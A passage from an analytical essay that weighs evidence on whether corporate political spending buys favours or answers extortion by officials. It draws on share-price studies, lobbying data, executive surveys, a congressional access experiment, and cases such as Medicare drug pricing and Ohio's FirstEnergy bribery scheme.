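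In *Did Firms Profit from Soft Money?* (2004), Stephen Ansolabehere, James Snyder and Michiko Ueda found that the ban on soft money had no detectable effect on the share prices of companies that had been donating it.

The result is stronger evidence against large favours than against extortion. If the ban saved a company worth $20 billion from giving $500,000 a year, the saving would be worth $10 million when discounted at 5 percent. That is 0.05 percent of the company's value, too small a change for any event study to detect. The loss of a favour worth billions would be much easier to detect. Investors might also have expected companies to find other ways to give, which would have reduced the effect on share prices under either explanation.

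Share prices responded to a later reform in the opposite way to what extortion predicts. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* examines the 2007 Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, which tightened the rules on lobbyists. Companies that spent more on lobbying relative to their assets had worse abnormal returns around the act's passage. The result held when companies that did no lobbying were included. Investors apparently thought lobbying was worth more to these companies than it cost.

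This is still not decisive, because limits on payment hurt even an extorted company if officials would carry out their threats anyway. McChesney expects them to do so with drug price controls. Before looking at share prices, he would need to say which threats officials would carry out anyway.

Better evidence for extortion comes from a change in the other direction, when the US Supreme Court narrowed the range of official acts that federal bribery law covers. The June 2016 decision overturned the corruption conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia. A study that its researchers summarise on LexBlog found that the shares of regulated companies in areas with high corruption had negative abnormal returns after the decision. If these companies had been bribing officials for favours, they should have benefited, because the decision made bribery safer. They also began to hold more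 cash, presumably to buy political protection.

The researchers did not observe any bribes, so the purpose of the cash is a guess. They also found that companies vulnerable to extortion benefited from weaker government enforcement after the decision, which partly offset the harm. The contest model provides an alternative explanation for the fall in share prices. If bribery became safer for every company competing for the same contracts, each might have to spend more without becoming more likely to win. Even so, these losses are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies were simply buying favours at a good price.

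Reformers have also suggested that companies should disclose their political spending and get shareholders' approval for it, because they think it is risky and managers often waste money on it. *Risky Business* reports evidence against the claim that mandatory disclosure and approval reduce risk and raise a company's value. This gives some reason to doubt that managers are merely indulging themselves, but any benefit to shareholders could come from winning favours or from preventing harm.

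### Energy companies and the climate bill

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. The Senate did not take it up. If the bill had been a way for politicians to raise money, we would expect companies to have paid mainly to stop it.

Delmas, Lim and Nairn-Birch (2015), in *Corporate Environmental Performance and Lobbying*, found that companies lobbied on both sides of climate policy. They combined emissions data with lobbying reports from 2006 to 2009, giving 3,194 company-year observations. Companies lobbied on climate change in 460 of these, and the annual count rose from 54 in 2006 to 160 in 2009. Both the dirtiest and the cleanest companies were active, while those in the middle had less at stake. In 2008 Southern Company, one of the highest-polluting power generators,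 spent an estimated $14 million on climate lobbying. Pacific Gas and Electric, one of the cleanest utilities, spent an estimated $27 million. It supported a cap on emissions and left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 because the Chamber opposed one.

These amounts are probably too high, because lobbying reports give a single total for all the issues they cover, and Delmas and colleagues counted all of it whenever a report mentioned climate change. The overall pattern is still informative. Clean companies wanted a rule that would cost their rivals more than it cost them, which is rent-seeking even if the rule was good for the public. A politician can collect money from both sides of such a dispute, as happened with product-liability legislation. But Congress considered the product-liability bill year after year, whereas it considered no other major climate bill in the years immediately after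 Waxman-Markey.

In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) estimated how lobbying affected a climate bill's chances of becoming law. They first identified the companies that could expect to gain or lose from the bill by comparing share prices with the odds in a prediction market, where people bet on whether it would become law. A company whose shares fell when the odds rose could expect to lose. Meng and Rode then used a model of lobbying to estimate the effect of each group's spending. They concluded that lobbying reduced the probability of enactment from 55 to 42 percent, and that opponents' spending was more effective than supporters'.

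They valued the expected climate damage from those 13 points at $60 billion, which implies that the bill would have prevented about $460 billion in damage. If that is roughly right, companies' defensive spending did the public great harm, and McChesney's argument that such payments can leave the public better off does not apply to this kind of bill. The estimates depend on how well a thinly traded betting market measured the bill's chances, on the model of lobbying, and on the value assigned to climate damage. They also don't show whether any legislator asked for the money.

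In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang collected all the federal energy legislation of the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying on it. She then estimated a model in which companies spend money to change a policy's chance of becoming law. Lobbying had a very small effect on that chance, but the average return on lobbying was over 130 percent.

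This is possible because the policies were worth so much. Suppose a company spends $100,000 on lobbying and raises the chance of a $500 million benefit by 0.05 percentage points. The expected gain is $250,000, a return of 150 percent, even though the lobbying will almost certainly make no difference. The same arithmetic applies to a company trying to avoid a $500 million loss. Kang's model begins with companies deciding how much to spend on each policy, so it cannot be used to test whether politicians proposed some of those policies to attract the spending.

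### Contributions and electricity prices

Studies of electric utilities can measure more directly what companies gain, because state regulators set the utilities' rate of profit. In *Power Play*, Van Orden (2023) studied the repeal of a 1935 federal law that had barred some utility holding companies from giving company money to political campaigns. After the 2005 repeal, these companies could give directly in 30 states, but state law still banned corporate contributions in the other 20. The companies could use PACs in every state throughout the period.

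Van Orden examined 246 decisions from 2000 to 2015 on utilities' return on equity, the rate of profit that regulators allow on shareholders' investment. He compared how allowed returns changed after the repeal in the 30 states where contributions had become legal and in the 20 states with bans. Regulators in the 30 states allowed returns about 0.4 percentage points higher than the change in the other 20 would predict. A holding company's average contributions in one of the 30 states also rose by about $46,000 a year relative to the states with bans.

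According to the publisher's summary of Van Orden's paper, an extra $45,000 a year in contributions led to about $4 million a year in extra returns. The $4 million is 0.4 percent of the $1 billion that shareholders are assumed to have financed at a typical utility, or half of its $2 billion in regulated assets. The estimate of 0.4 points is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about 0.9 points.

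Some evidence suggests that the money mattered. Utilities increased their contributions to candidates most in years when regulators were setting new rates, and they gave more to candidates who won but not to those who lost. Van Orden found an effect on returns of about 0.5 points where the legislature helps choose regulators and no significant effect elsewhere. The repeal also allowed more mergers, which could have affected returns, but the result held when he compared utilities in the same holding company.

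Other results fit Van Orden's conclusion less well. In states that cap corporate contributions, giving rose by only about $16,000 a year, compared with $64,000 in states without a cap. If contributions were raising returns, returns should have risen less in the capped states, but they rose by about the same amount in both groups. Utilities that the 1935 law had never restricted also gave more after 2005 in the states that allowed corporate contributions, so something other than the repeal may have increased contributions there. However, these utilities did not systematically receive higher returns, which supports Van Orden's conclusion.

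He also argues that utilities targeted Democratic governors, whom he assumes to be less friendly to them. Such targeting would be consistent with extraction, since hostile officials can make more credible threats, but his evidence for it is weak. The estimated increase in rate-setting years was about $4,400 for Democratic governors and $4,200 for Republicans. The difference is trivial, and only the Democratic estimate passes even a lenient test of statistical significance. There is better evidence that the effect on returns was larger under Democrats, at 0.8 points compared with 0.2 under Republicans.

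Higher returns suggest that utilities were buying favours, but this depends on the baseline. If regulators cut returns from 11 to 10 percent in states with bans and from 11 to 10.4 percent in the others, Van Orden's method would show a gain of 0.4 points even though every utility's return had fallen. The utilities might then say they had only defended what they already had. But regulators are supposed to allow returns similar to those on investments of equal risk, so returns should fall when interest rates do. A utility that pays to prevent that is still keeping money that customers would otherwise have saved.

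Customers may have received nothing in return. According to a conference abstract of Van Orden's paper, published by WEAI, an economists' association, utilities invested more after the repeal because they could earn more on each dollar invested. He found no improvement in the reliability or efficiency of the electricity grid.

*Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* reports that from 1999 to 2010 utilities increased their contributions to state politicians as the number of organised groups opposing them at regulatory hearings rose. The increase was larger when regulators were inexperienced or close to reappointment. This spending was defensive, but the pressure came from groups such as consumer advocates, who were not asking for money. The utilities wanted politicians' support against these groups.

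Companies can also use contributions to warn regulators. Van Orden cites Gordon and Hafer (2005), who found that nuclear power companies could reduce the monitoring they faced by making large donations, which signalled that they were willing to fight. The company would then be threatening the official, as in the models of Dal Bó and colleagues.

Results from other regulated industries conflict. Van Orden notes that Fouirnaies and Fowler (2021) used changes in state campaign finance laws to study insurance companies and found that looser rules did not lead to better treatment for the companies. Lim and Yurukoglu (2018) found no relationship between those laws and utilities' returns, though they did not account for the federal ban that applied until 2005. Van Orden's paper is therefore good evidence that contributions can influence a regulator through politicians, but not that they usually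 do.

### Why companies spend so little

Tullock observed that political spending is tiny compared with what government controls, which is a problem for both explanations. If companies can buy valuable favours cheaply, they should keep buying until the favours are no longer cheap. Politicians who can threaten whole industries should also be able to collect far more than they do. Ansolabehere and colleagues give examples of the gap between spending and what government controls.

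| Industry | Political contributions | What government provided |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million in 2000 | $134 billion in contracts in 2000 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million in 2000 | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies in 1999 |
| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million in 2000 | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports in 2000 |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million in 2000 | Almost $1 billion in price supports in a 2002 law |
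| Sugar producers | $192,000 in 1985 | More than $5 billion over five years |

Some of these comparisons exaggerate the puzzle. Defence contractors have to build things for their $134 billion, so only part of it is rent. Sugar is a better example, because consumers pay producers higher prices and get nothing extra in return. The sugar programme won a crucial House vote by 267 to 146, but one estimate by the economist Thomas Stratmann implies that it would have lost by 203 to 210 without the industry's contributions.

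Sugar seems to be unusual. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 studies of PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about three-quarters of the estimates, contributions had no statistically significant effect or the opposite of the expected effect. Cause and effect are hard to separate in these studies because donors tend to support legislators who already agree with them. The researchers therefore examined how the same House members' votes changed as the contributions they received changed between 1978 and 1994. They measured votes using the US Chamber of Commerce's ratings, which run from 0 to 100 according to how often a member votes with the Chamber.

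"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003) concludes that most political giving is a form of consumption, like giving to charity. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion that candidates and parties raised in the 2000 cycle, and the average donor gave $115. Ninety-four top executives at large corporations gave only about 0.05 percent of their pay. The paper also tests whether contributions affect how members of Congress vote. In a simple analysis, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs changed the rating of a member's voting record by at most 2 points, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican changed it by more than 30. The effect of contributions disappeared when the analysis compared members only with themselves at other times.

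This account is convincing for most individual donors but less so for companies. Ansolabehere and colleagues accept that business groups usually behave like investors, giving more to party leaders and to members of powerful committees. Their figures also leave out lobbying. According to Delmas and colleagues, companies typically spend about five times as much on lobbying as they give through PACs.

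McChesney objects that the puzzle confuses the total value of a policy with the price of the last vote needed to pass it. Water is worth more to us than diamonds, but it is cheaper because one more glass is easy to get. Similarly, a company doesn't need to pay legislators who already support it, and it can buy the remaining votes from whoever will sell them for the least. That explains how a valuable policy could be cheap, but not why so many companies don't take advantage of the low price. Ansolabehere and colleagues found that 40 percent of the 500 largest US companies had no PAC.

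Voting records are also a poor place to look for extraction, because a legislator who takes money to drop a bill never has to vote on it. Ansolabehere and colleagues acknowledge that legislators in key positions might collect large donations under threat without changing policy much. But the average corporate PAC contribution they found was about $1,400, and only 4 percent of PAC contributions were at or near the $10,000 limit. An official extracting money through threats would probably demand closer to the limit. At least through PACs, donors do not seem to have paid much for either favours or protection.

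More recent work has looked for returns to contributions in share prices. In *Quid Pro Quo?* (2020), Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch compared companies whose PACs had supported narrow winners with companies whose PACs had supported narrow losers. Luck largely decides very close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Companies gained no detectable value when their candidates won. Van Orden notes that a similar earlier study by Akey (2015) reached a different conclusion.

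Fowler and colleagues' result is evidence against the idea that a contribution buys a valuable favour from each recipient. It is weaker evidence about extraction, because a company that pays a politician to leave it alone gains nothing when he wins and might even prefer that he lose. The study also measures the value of one more friendly politician, which could be small for a company that already has many.

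Companies do at least seem to decide carefully whom to support. *The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) tracked corporate PACs' contributions to House candidates from 2000 to 2024 and examined how they changed after shootings that drew attention to gun violence. After fatal school shootings, contributions to Republicans fell by 70.3 percent in competitive districts and by 60.9 percent in safe Democratic districts, but did not fall in safe Republican districts. In the competitive districts, contributions returned to normal within nine months, and companies did not give more to Democrats in the meantime.

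Baldwin and colleagues infer that companies stop giving only where the risk to their reputation is high or the relationship is worth little. If those Republicans had been extorting the contributions, companies might have been more afraid to stop. But the companies kept giving to candidates in safe Republican districts, who were the most likely to hold power afterwards, as a company would whether it was buying favours or paying for protection. The pauses also suggest that bad publicity alone does not change corporate giving for long.

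### Which explanation fits each sector

Evidence from the drug industry supports the view that companies mostly spend to avoid losses. Investors took the Clinton plan seriously, and the companies most exposed to regulation limited their prices. The lasting fall in share prices is consistent with rent extraction, but it was probably too large for recorded political payments to explain, and the price restraint benefited customers. Showing that politicians were extorting these companies would require evidence that the politicians offered to drop price controls in return for money.

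There is better evidence in the energy industry of companies trying to influence policy for their own benefit. If Van Orden's estimates are right, the utilities he studied earned more than they would have without the repeal, and the cleanest companies lobbied for a climate rule that would hurt their competitors. Criminal cases show that some utilities went further and paid bribes. Opponents of the climate bill were spending defensively, but the bill's supporters apparently wanted it to pass. The oil companies' restraint on heating-oil prices was the clearest response to a political threat, and it again benefited customers.

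There is much less evidence on technology companies. The nearest comes from telecommunications, where de Figueiredo and Edwards (2007), cited by Van Orden, found that companies which contributed more got more favourable decisions from regulators. This supports the view that companies buy favours. But telephone companies resemble electric utilities more than software companies or chip makers, because a regulator set prices in their industry. We cannot use the telecommunications data to test Sidak's view that successful innovators such as Microsoft would be the natural targets for extraction.

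## Surveys, interviews and field experiments

Researchers can ask the people who make and receive political payments who approached whom, but both sides have reasons to give misleading answers. An executive would rather look like a victim of extortion than a buyer of favours, and an official who had threatened a company would be unlikely to admit it. An experiment can avoid this problem by recording what officials do, but the main one measured who got meetings, which provides little evidence about whether donors got the policies they wanted.

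### Why companies keep lobbyists

Lee Drutman, in *The Business Of America is Lobbying*, reports on interviews with 60 lobbyists between October 2007 and March 2008. Thirty-one worked for companies in drugs, high technology, retail and finance, 14 worked for trade associations in the same industries, and 15 were lobbyists for hire. He asked the 31 company lobbyists to rate seven reasons for keeping a Washington office on a scale from 1 to 7.

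| Reason for keeping a Washington office | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting against harmful changes in policy | 6.2 | 7 |
| Seeking favourable changes in policy | 5.7 | 5 |
| Maintaining relationships with policymakers | 5.7 | 6 |
| Handling compliance, licences and other regulatory business | 4.4 | 5 |
| Responding to critics and bad publicity | 4.3 | 4 |
| Other companies in the industry are active | 4.2 | 4 |
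| Government buys the company's products | 3.6 | 2 |

The lobbyists rated protection highest, and at least half gave it the top score, so its lead is larger than the averages suggest. Drutman instead emphasises the second row, arguing that lobbyists would not rate seeking favourable changes so highly if their companies lobbied only in reaction to government.

The ratings show what companies want but not who started the exchange, because none of the seven reasons was a demand from an official. A lobbyist fighting a sincere bill and one responding to a shakedown would both have given the first reason a 7. The third reason is just as ambiguous, because a company may maintain a relationship to ask for things or to stay out of trouble.

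Drutman takes the low score for rivals' activity as evidence against an arms race. That counts somewhat against the contest model, in which each company spends because its rivals do, although companies could still compete fiercely over a particular contract or licence.

About half of the company lobbyists told Drutman that they had to persuade sceptical managers of their value. One pharmaceutical lobbyist thought that anyone who couldn't earn back 10 or 100 times his costs was not doing his job. Lobbyists under this pressure have a reason to exaggerate both the favours they win and the disasters they prevent.

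### Companies that come for protection and stay

Drutman also compiled the lobbying histories of the firms in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1981 to 2005. In a typical year, about 97 percent of the firms with a Washington lobbyist still had one the next year. At that rate, nearly three-quarters would still have one after a decade, regardless of what had happened to the issue that first led them to lobby.

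Congress's interest in their industries was much less steady. Up to 1995, drug, technology and financial companies tended to have more lobbyists in years when Congress held more hearings about them. From 1997 to 2004, the relationship was negative in all three industries. Eight years is too short to conclude much from the negative relationship, but lobbying clearly did not fall when the number of hearings did.

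His explanation is that companies learn to lobby. A Washington office sends headquarters a stream of political news, managers become more confident that they can affect the outcome, and the lobbyists argue for doing more. One lobbyist recalled his boss saying, "You've taught us to do things we didn't know could ever be done." If this is right, companies spend so little compared with what government controls partly because many of them haven't yet found out what lobbying can do for them.

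The drug industry is the clearest example. A lobbyist told Drutman that it had been "just sort of drifting along" until 1994, when it faced the Clinton health plan. McChesney and others studied that threat. In 2003 the industry won a valuable favour when Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, without requiring the government to negotiate bulk prices. Drutman cites an estimate that the law was worth $242 billion to drug companies over ten years.

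"Defensive" therefore makes sense only as a label for one company's position on one provision at one time. Even within a single bill, the drug companies wanted the new Medicare money (offensive) and wanted to keep price negotiation out (defensive). An AI developer that opens a Washington office to fight a licensing bill may be using the same lobbyists to ask for subsidies five years later. An official's threat, sincere or not, can harm the public in this way by turning a company with no interest in politics into a practised rent-seeker.

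Drutman probably overstates how much lobbying is offensive. He identified the industries' lobbying issues from the year-end legislative reviews in *CQ Weekly*, a magazine about Congress, and almost all of them were changes that the industries wanted. But a bill that lobbyists kill early is unlikely to appear in a review of the year's main legislation, and a fetcher bill can draw contributions without advancing far. His method would therefore miss most shakedowns and much ordinary defensive lobbying.

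Drutman's records show that high-technology lobbying was already growing before the government's 1998 antitrust suit against Microsoft. The industry had won legal protection for chip designs in 1984, and by 1992 it was pressing for looser export controls. Its lobbyists nonetheless often described the suit as the industry's wake-up call, which is a more sympathetic account of why it lobbied.

### What executives say about pressure to give

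Much of the survey evidence on pressure to donate comes from the Committee for Economic Development, a policy group led by business executives. It has long wanted tighter rules on political money. In *Testimony of Charles E.M. Kolb* (2000), the committee's president told the Senate that corporations were the largest source of soft money. The committee, Warren Buffett, Paul Volcker and other business leaders later filed a Supreme Court brief defending the 2002 ban on soft money. They argued that it was "extracted" from corporations that feared the consequences of not giving.

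The polling firm Zogby surveyed 301 executives for the committee after the soft-money ban took effect. According to Roll Call's *Business Likes Soft-Money Ban, But Wants More* (2005), 73 percent said the ban was good both for them personally and for the country, but 65 percent said they still felt pressure to make major political contributions. The committee nonetheless reported that executives were "no longer being 'shaken down'". Either the remaining pressure was milder than a shakedown or, as McChesney would expect, the demands had moved to other kinds of giving.

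In 2010 the Supreme Court's Citizens United decision allowed companies to spend their own money on elections, as long as they acted independently of candidates. Zogby then surveyed another 301 business leaders, and six in ten said there was pressure to contribute to political efforts, according to the Committee for Economic Development's *New Business Poll Shows Discontent With Undisclosed Campaign Expenditures Following Citizens United*. That is slightly lower than the 2005 figure, but with samples of this size each result has a margin of error of five or six points. The earlier survey also measured what executives felt, while this one measured whether they thought pressure existed.

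A more serious problem is that "pressure" is ambiguous. It could mean a call from a committee chairman with a pending bill, a request from a trade association or from a colleague raising money for a friend, or the knowledge that competitors are giving. Only the chairman's call is close to rent extraction, and it would have to include a threat to count.

The committee's 2013 survey was an online poll of 302 executives, conducted by a Democratic and a Republican polling firm. Business leaders described the system as "pay-to-play", which HuffPost's *Urgently Needed* takes to mean that those who give no money to a campaign should expect no access. Almost 90 percent wanted limits on election spending by individuals, companies and outside groups. The survey did not make it clearer whether companies are buyers or victims in this system. The trade magazine Financial Advisor covered it under two headlines.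 *Business Leaders Say They Wield Too Much Political Influence* makes companies sound like buyers, while *Business Executives Call Political Giving Pay to Play* fits either reading.

The committee has used both descriptions. By 2011 Kolb was telling executives to stay out of campaign spending because many of his colleagues saw it as "just another form of rent-seeking", according to Roll Call's *Business Think Tank Warns Against Political Contributions* (2011). His successor, Steve Odland, spoke in 2013 of an impression that money was "being used to buy politicians". The committee wanted limits on political money throughout, and either description can be used to argue for them.

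The committee's samples may also be unusual. IVN's *Survey*, a news report on the 2013 poll, notes that the pollsters left out people with no party preference. But a Business Week poll of 400 executives during the Clinton administration also found support for a soft-money ban, at 68 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hard on 'Soft Money'*.

These polls are old, and the officials now dealing with AI companies have different habits and powers. A more recent academic survey of US corporate leaders, *The Partisan Realignment of American Business*, is about party loyalty. Its *Supplementary Appendix* (2025) reports that the researchers solicited 10,000 people, compared with the committee's samples of about 300. Party loyalty could also affect answers about pressure. An executive who dislikes the party in power is probably quicker to call a request for money a shakedown, so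 any new survey about pressure should record which party each respondent supports.

### Why would donors want a ban?

McChesney takes donors' support for limits on giving as a sign that they feel pressured. The law professor Robert Sitkoff applies the same reasoning to executives who backed the soft-money ban in *Politics and the Business Corporation* (2003). Edward Kangas, then global chairman of the accounting firm Deloitte, wrote that "what has been called legalized bribery looks like extortion to us". David Boren, a former Democratic senator from Oklahoma, testified that large donors had told him they felt "shaken down". Boren had left office and so had less to lose by saying this, but he was repeating the donors' account and did not describe making any threats himself.

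Sitkoff finds the same pattern a century earlier. In the 1896 presidential election, Mark Hanna, William McKinley's chief fundraiser, assessed banks at a quarter of one percent of their capital and Standard Oil at $250,000. By 1900 he was returning contributions above or below the assessed amount. In 1907 Congress made it a crime for companies to contribute to federal candidates, and one financier said he welcomed the law as a serf would welcome his freedom.

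Hanna's assessments look more like a tax than a purchase. But the main issue in 1896 was monetary policy, and bankers had their own reasons to want McKinley to win. Willing donors also need a way to divide the bill and stop members from leaving others to pay it. A fixed percentage would do that, and so would Hanna's practice of telling companies what their competitors had pledged.

Sitkoff gives a second explanation for why businesses support limits on donations, which does not depend on extortion. One manager said that most businesses would rather not give, "but there's not going to be unilateral disarmament". In the contest model, donors support limits for the same reason.

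Before the ban, however, some companies unilaterally announced that they would not give soft money, including General Motors, Ford, Monsanto, Time Warner, Dell, Cisco and IBM. Their managers evidently thought that refusing would do them little harm, which fits the finding that donors' share prices did not react to the ban. The companies' refusal is hard to reconcile with either explanation, since they gave up any favours soft money bought and risked any punishment officials might have had in mind. These companies were also large and well known, so smaller ones might have felt less safe refusing.

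A company can want both protection from demands and the ability to buy favours. In 1907 Congress rejected stricter proposals, and companies could still route money through their managers' pay. Sitkoff suggests that this suited companies because they kept a way to influence legislation, though a slower and more expensive one, and gained an excuse for not responding quickly to an ultimatum.

### An experiment with 191 congressional offices

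Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran a field experiment for *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* instead of asking people about motives. In the summer of 2013 they worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. The group requested meetings with all 191 House members of one party who had not yet cosponsored the bill. In each district it had recruited about a dozen of its own members who had previously given to political campaigns and were willing to attend.

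Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into blocks of three that were as similar as possible in ideology, environmental voting record, years in Congress and a few other respects. They randomly picked one office in each block to receive an email that described the people who wanted to meet as donors. The other two offices received the same email, except that it described those people as constituents.

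| Who agreed to meet the group | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "donors" (64) |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| The member or any senior aide | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were more than three times as likely to meet a senior person (12 of 64 offices, against 7 of 127). These numbers are small, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The difference for meetings with members themselves is less certain. Being a donor had no clear effect on whether the group got a meeting at all.

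This is strong evidence that money affects access, because the random assignment rules out the usual objection that donors and politicians already agree with each other. The experiment provides almost no evidence about effects on policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, and several of them had never answered the emails. The proportion who cosponsored was the same in both groups, and the House didn't vote on the bill. Kalla and Broockman accept that these numbers are too small to show whether access changed anything.

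They also don't show why the offices favoured donors. The emails did not say that the donors had given to the member in question, so the offices weren't knowingly repaying a gift. They may have hoped for a contribution, wanted to keep the donors from supporting an opponent, or assumed that donors knew or cared more about the issue.

Whether the donors received a favour or paid a toll depends again on the baseline, which here is the access constituents are due without donating. If they are due a meeting with a junior aide, donors got something extra. If every constituent with a serious concern is due a hearing from someone senior, the offices were withholding it from people who hadn't donated. Senior staff have limited time, so an hour for donors may be an hour less for everyone else, even if nobody in the office thinks of donations as a charge for access.

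The visitors in this experiment wanted a law passed rather than dropped, and no office threatened anyone. An experiment on extortion would have to vary whether a company pays while an official has a measure pending that would hurt it, and few companies would agree to be assigned to refuse. The companies that gave up soft money before 2002 made a similar refusal, but by choice rather than random assignment. A comparison of how Congress and the agencies later treated those companies and their competitors that kept giving would test for extortion better than another survey about pressure.

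## Case histories from drugs, energy and technology

Prosecutors can tap phones, collect text messages and offer lighter sentences to people who testify, so they can find out who asked for a payment in ways that pollsters and economists can't. Two bribery cases in the electricity industry have produced unusually full records of this kind. But cases reach court because they are extreme, so they show how exchanges work but not how common such exchanges are. The drug and technology cases did not lead to bribery trials. The evidence for them comes from statutes, company statements, election filings and other kinds of lawsuit, and it is often harder to tell who acted first.

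### Medicare's drug prices

In 1999 and 2000, drug companies paid for television advertisements against President Clinton's plan to add prescription drugs to Medicare. They feared that a government buying medicines for about 40 million people would soon dictate the price. The law Congress passed in 2003 gave the companies those customers without making the government the single buyer. Private insurers would run the plans, and a "noninterference" clause barred the health secretary from interfering in their negotiations with manufacturers or imposing a price structure.

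The industry wanted this clause, and no public record shows an official demanding money for it. There was also a reasonable argument for it, since an insurer can bargain by threatening to leave a drug off its list of covered medicines, which the secretary could not do. Both parties had put similar language in Medicare bills in 2000. The Congressional Budget Office concluded in 2004 that removing the clause would have a negligible effect on federal spending. If that is right, most of the $242 billion benefit that Drutman cites came from other parts of the law.

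The bill passed the House by 220 votes to 215 after Republican leaders held the vote open for nearly three hours. The House ethics committee later admonished the majority leader, Tom DeLay, for a trade between politicians: he had offered to endorse a colleague's son for Congress in exchange for the colleague's vote. In January 2005 Billy Tauzin, who had chaired one of the committees that wrote the law, became president of the industry's main trade association. Tauzin, who had recently had cancer, said a drug had saved his life. Such a job could be a reward for past help, or the association may have wanted someone who knew Congress. Either way, data on campaign contributions do not include it.

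The House voted to remove the clause in 2007, but the Senate blocked the bill. In 2022 Congress created an exception in the Inflation Reduction Act, which passed the Senate by a single vote. Medicare now negotiates prices for a limited number of drugs that it spends heavily on and that have been sold for years without a generic competitor. A company that refuses must pay a steep tax on the drug's sales or withdraw its products from Medicare and Medicaid. The budget office expected negotiation to save about $100 billion over ten years. Companies replied that lower revenue would mean fewer new medicines, especially pills, which face negotiated prices sooner than biological drugs.

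Merck sued over Medicare's drug price negotiation programme in 2023, calling it "tantamount to extortion". The programme did threaten companies with a ruinous tax, but this was not rent extraction in the economic sense, because nobody offered to exempt a drug in return for a payment, and the savings went to Medicare and its patients. Federal appeals courts rejected several companies' challenges in 2025, reasoning that companies are free to leave Medicare. The first ten negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. The industry had won a concession the previous July, when Congress widened the exemption for rare-disease drugs.

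The favour lasted 19 years before Congress partly withdrew it. The industry lobbied throughout, but its spending evidently could not protect the clause once a narrow majority was determined to change it.

### Tariffs and the 2025 drug agreements

In 2025 the government acted first. In April the Commerce Department opened an investigation into whether imported medicines endangered national security, the legal step before certain tariffs. In July Trump wrote to 17 large drug companies asking them to match the lower prices they charged in other rich countries. He gave them 60 days and said that if they refused, the government would "deploy every tool in our arsenal". On September 25 he announced a 100 percent tariff on imported branded drugs, to start on October 1, except for companies that were building American factories.

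Pfizer reached an agreement on September 30. It would charge Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, the same prices it charged abroad, and sell some medicines directly to patients at a discount. It also promised to invest $70 billion in American research and manufacturing. In return it got a three-year reprieve from the tariffs. By mid-January 2026, 16 of the 17 companies had announced agreements. The general tariff had not started on October 1, which is consistent with the threat having worked, but the administration may also not have been ready to impose it.

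The administration had a serious public-interest case. By its account, Americans make up less than 5 percent of the world's population but supply about three-quarters of drug companies' profits. Other governments hold prices down and leave Americans to pay for the research. The research organisation RAND estimated that in 2022 American prices for brand-name drugs were more than three times those in other rich countries, even after allowing for rebates. Reliance on foreign factories could also leave patients without medicines in a crisis. On this view, Trump was acting for patients when he used the only pressure that would move companies that had resisted lower prices for decades.

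The benefit to patients is hard to measure. Medicaid already received large compulsory rebates, so foreign prices may not be much lower than what it was already paying. Companies may have counted investments they had already planned. Pfizer said the specific terms would remain confidential, and the other announcements were also summaries, not contracts.

The exchange still fits the definition of rent extraction closely. Unusually, if prices fell as promised, the payment went mostly to patients and taxpayers, much as the benefit of the drug makers' price restraint did during the debate over the 1993 health plan. Whether the companies lost anything they were entitled to depends on the baseline. They had imported most medicines free of tariffs since a 1994 trade agreement, but no agreement entitled them to charge Americans more than they charged Germans.

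Pfizer's shares rose nearly 7 percent on the day of its agreement, and its chief executive, Albert Bourla, said the company now had "certainty and stability" on tariffs and prices. Investors therefore thought the concessions cost less than the threat they removed. We cannot tell from one day's rise how much of the earlier damage remained, which McChesney's share-price test requires us to know.

The 2022 law and the 2025 agreements both aimed to lower drug prices, but the agreements gave officials much more opportunity to seek payments for themselves or their party, even if nobody did so in this case. Under the law, Medicare chooses drugs by criteria written into the statute and publishes the prices. In 2025 each company bargained separately with an administration that could tax its imports, and outsiders could not check whether two companies had received the same treatment.

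### FirstEnergy and House Bill 6

In 2016 a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, was losing money on two nuclear plants, and FirstEnergy wanted the state to rescue them. Larry Householder, a Republican who had just returned to the Ohio House, wanted to be its Speaker and needed money to elect members who would vote for him. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, describes what followed in *United States v. Householder* (2025).

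In early 2017, Householder and his strategist had two dinners in Washington with FirstEnergy executives, where each side described what it needed. Michael Dowling, a company vice president, told the strategist to set up a "social welfare" non-profit so that Householder could receive "undisclosed and unlimited contributions". The company then pledged $1 million. As far as the record shows, FirstEnergy made the first offer, though Householder needed little persuading. The non-profit, Generation Now, spent the money on staff, candidates loyal to Householder and some of his personal expenses.

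| Period | What FirstEnergy wanted | Approximate payments |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A Speaker who would help | $1 million |
| 2018 | Victory for his candidates | $1.9 million |
| Spring and summer 2019 | Passage of House Bill 6 | $15 million |
| August to October 2019 | No public vote on repeal | $38 million |

Householder became Speaker in January 2019. Over the next few months, FirstEnergy's executives edited drafts of the rescue bill on paper, and a lobbyist carried them back and forth about a dozen times to avoid leaving an electronic trace.

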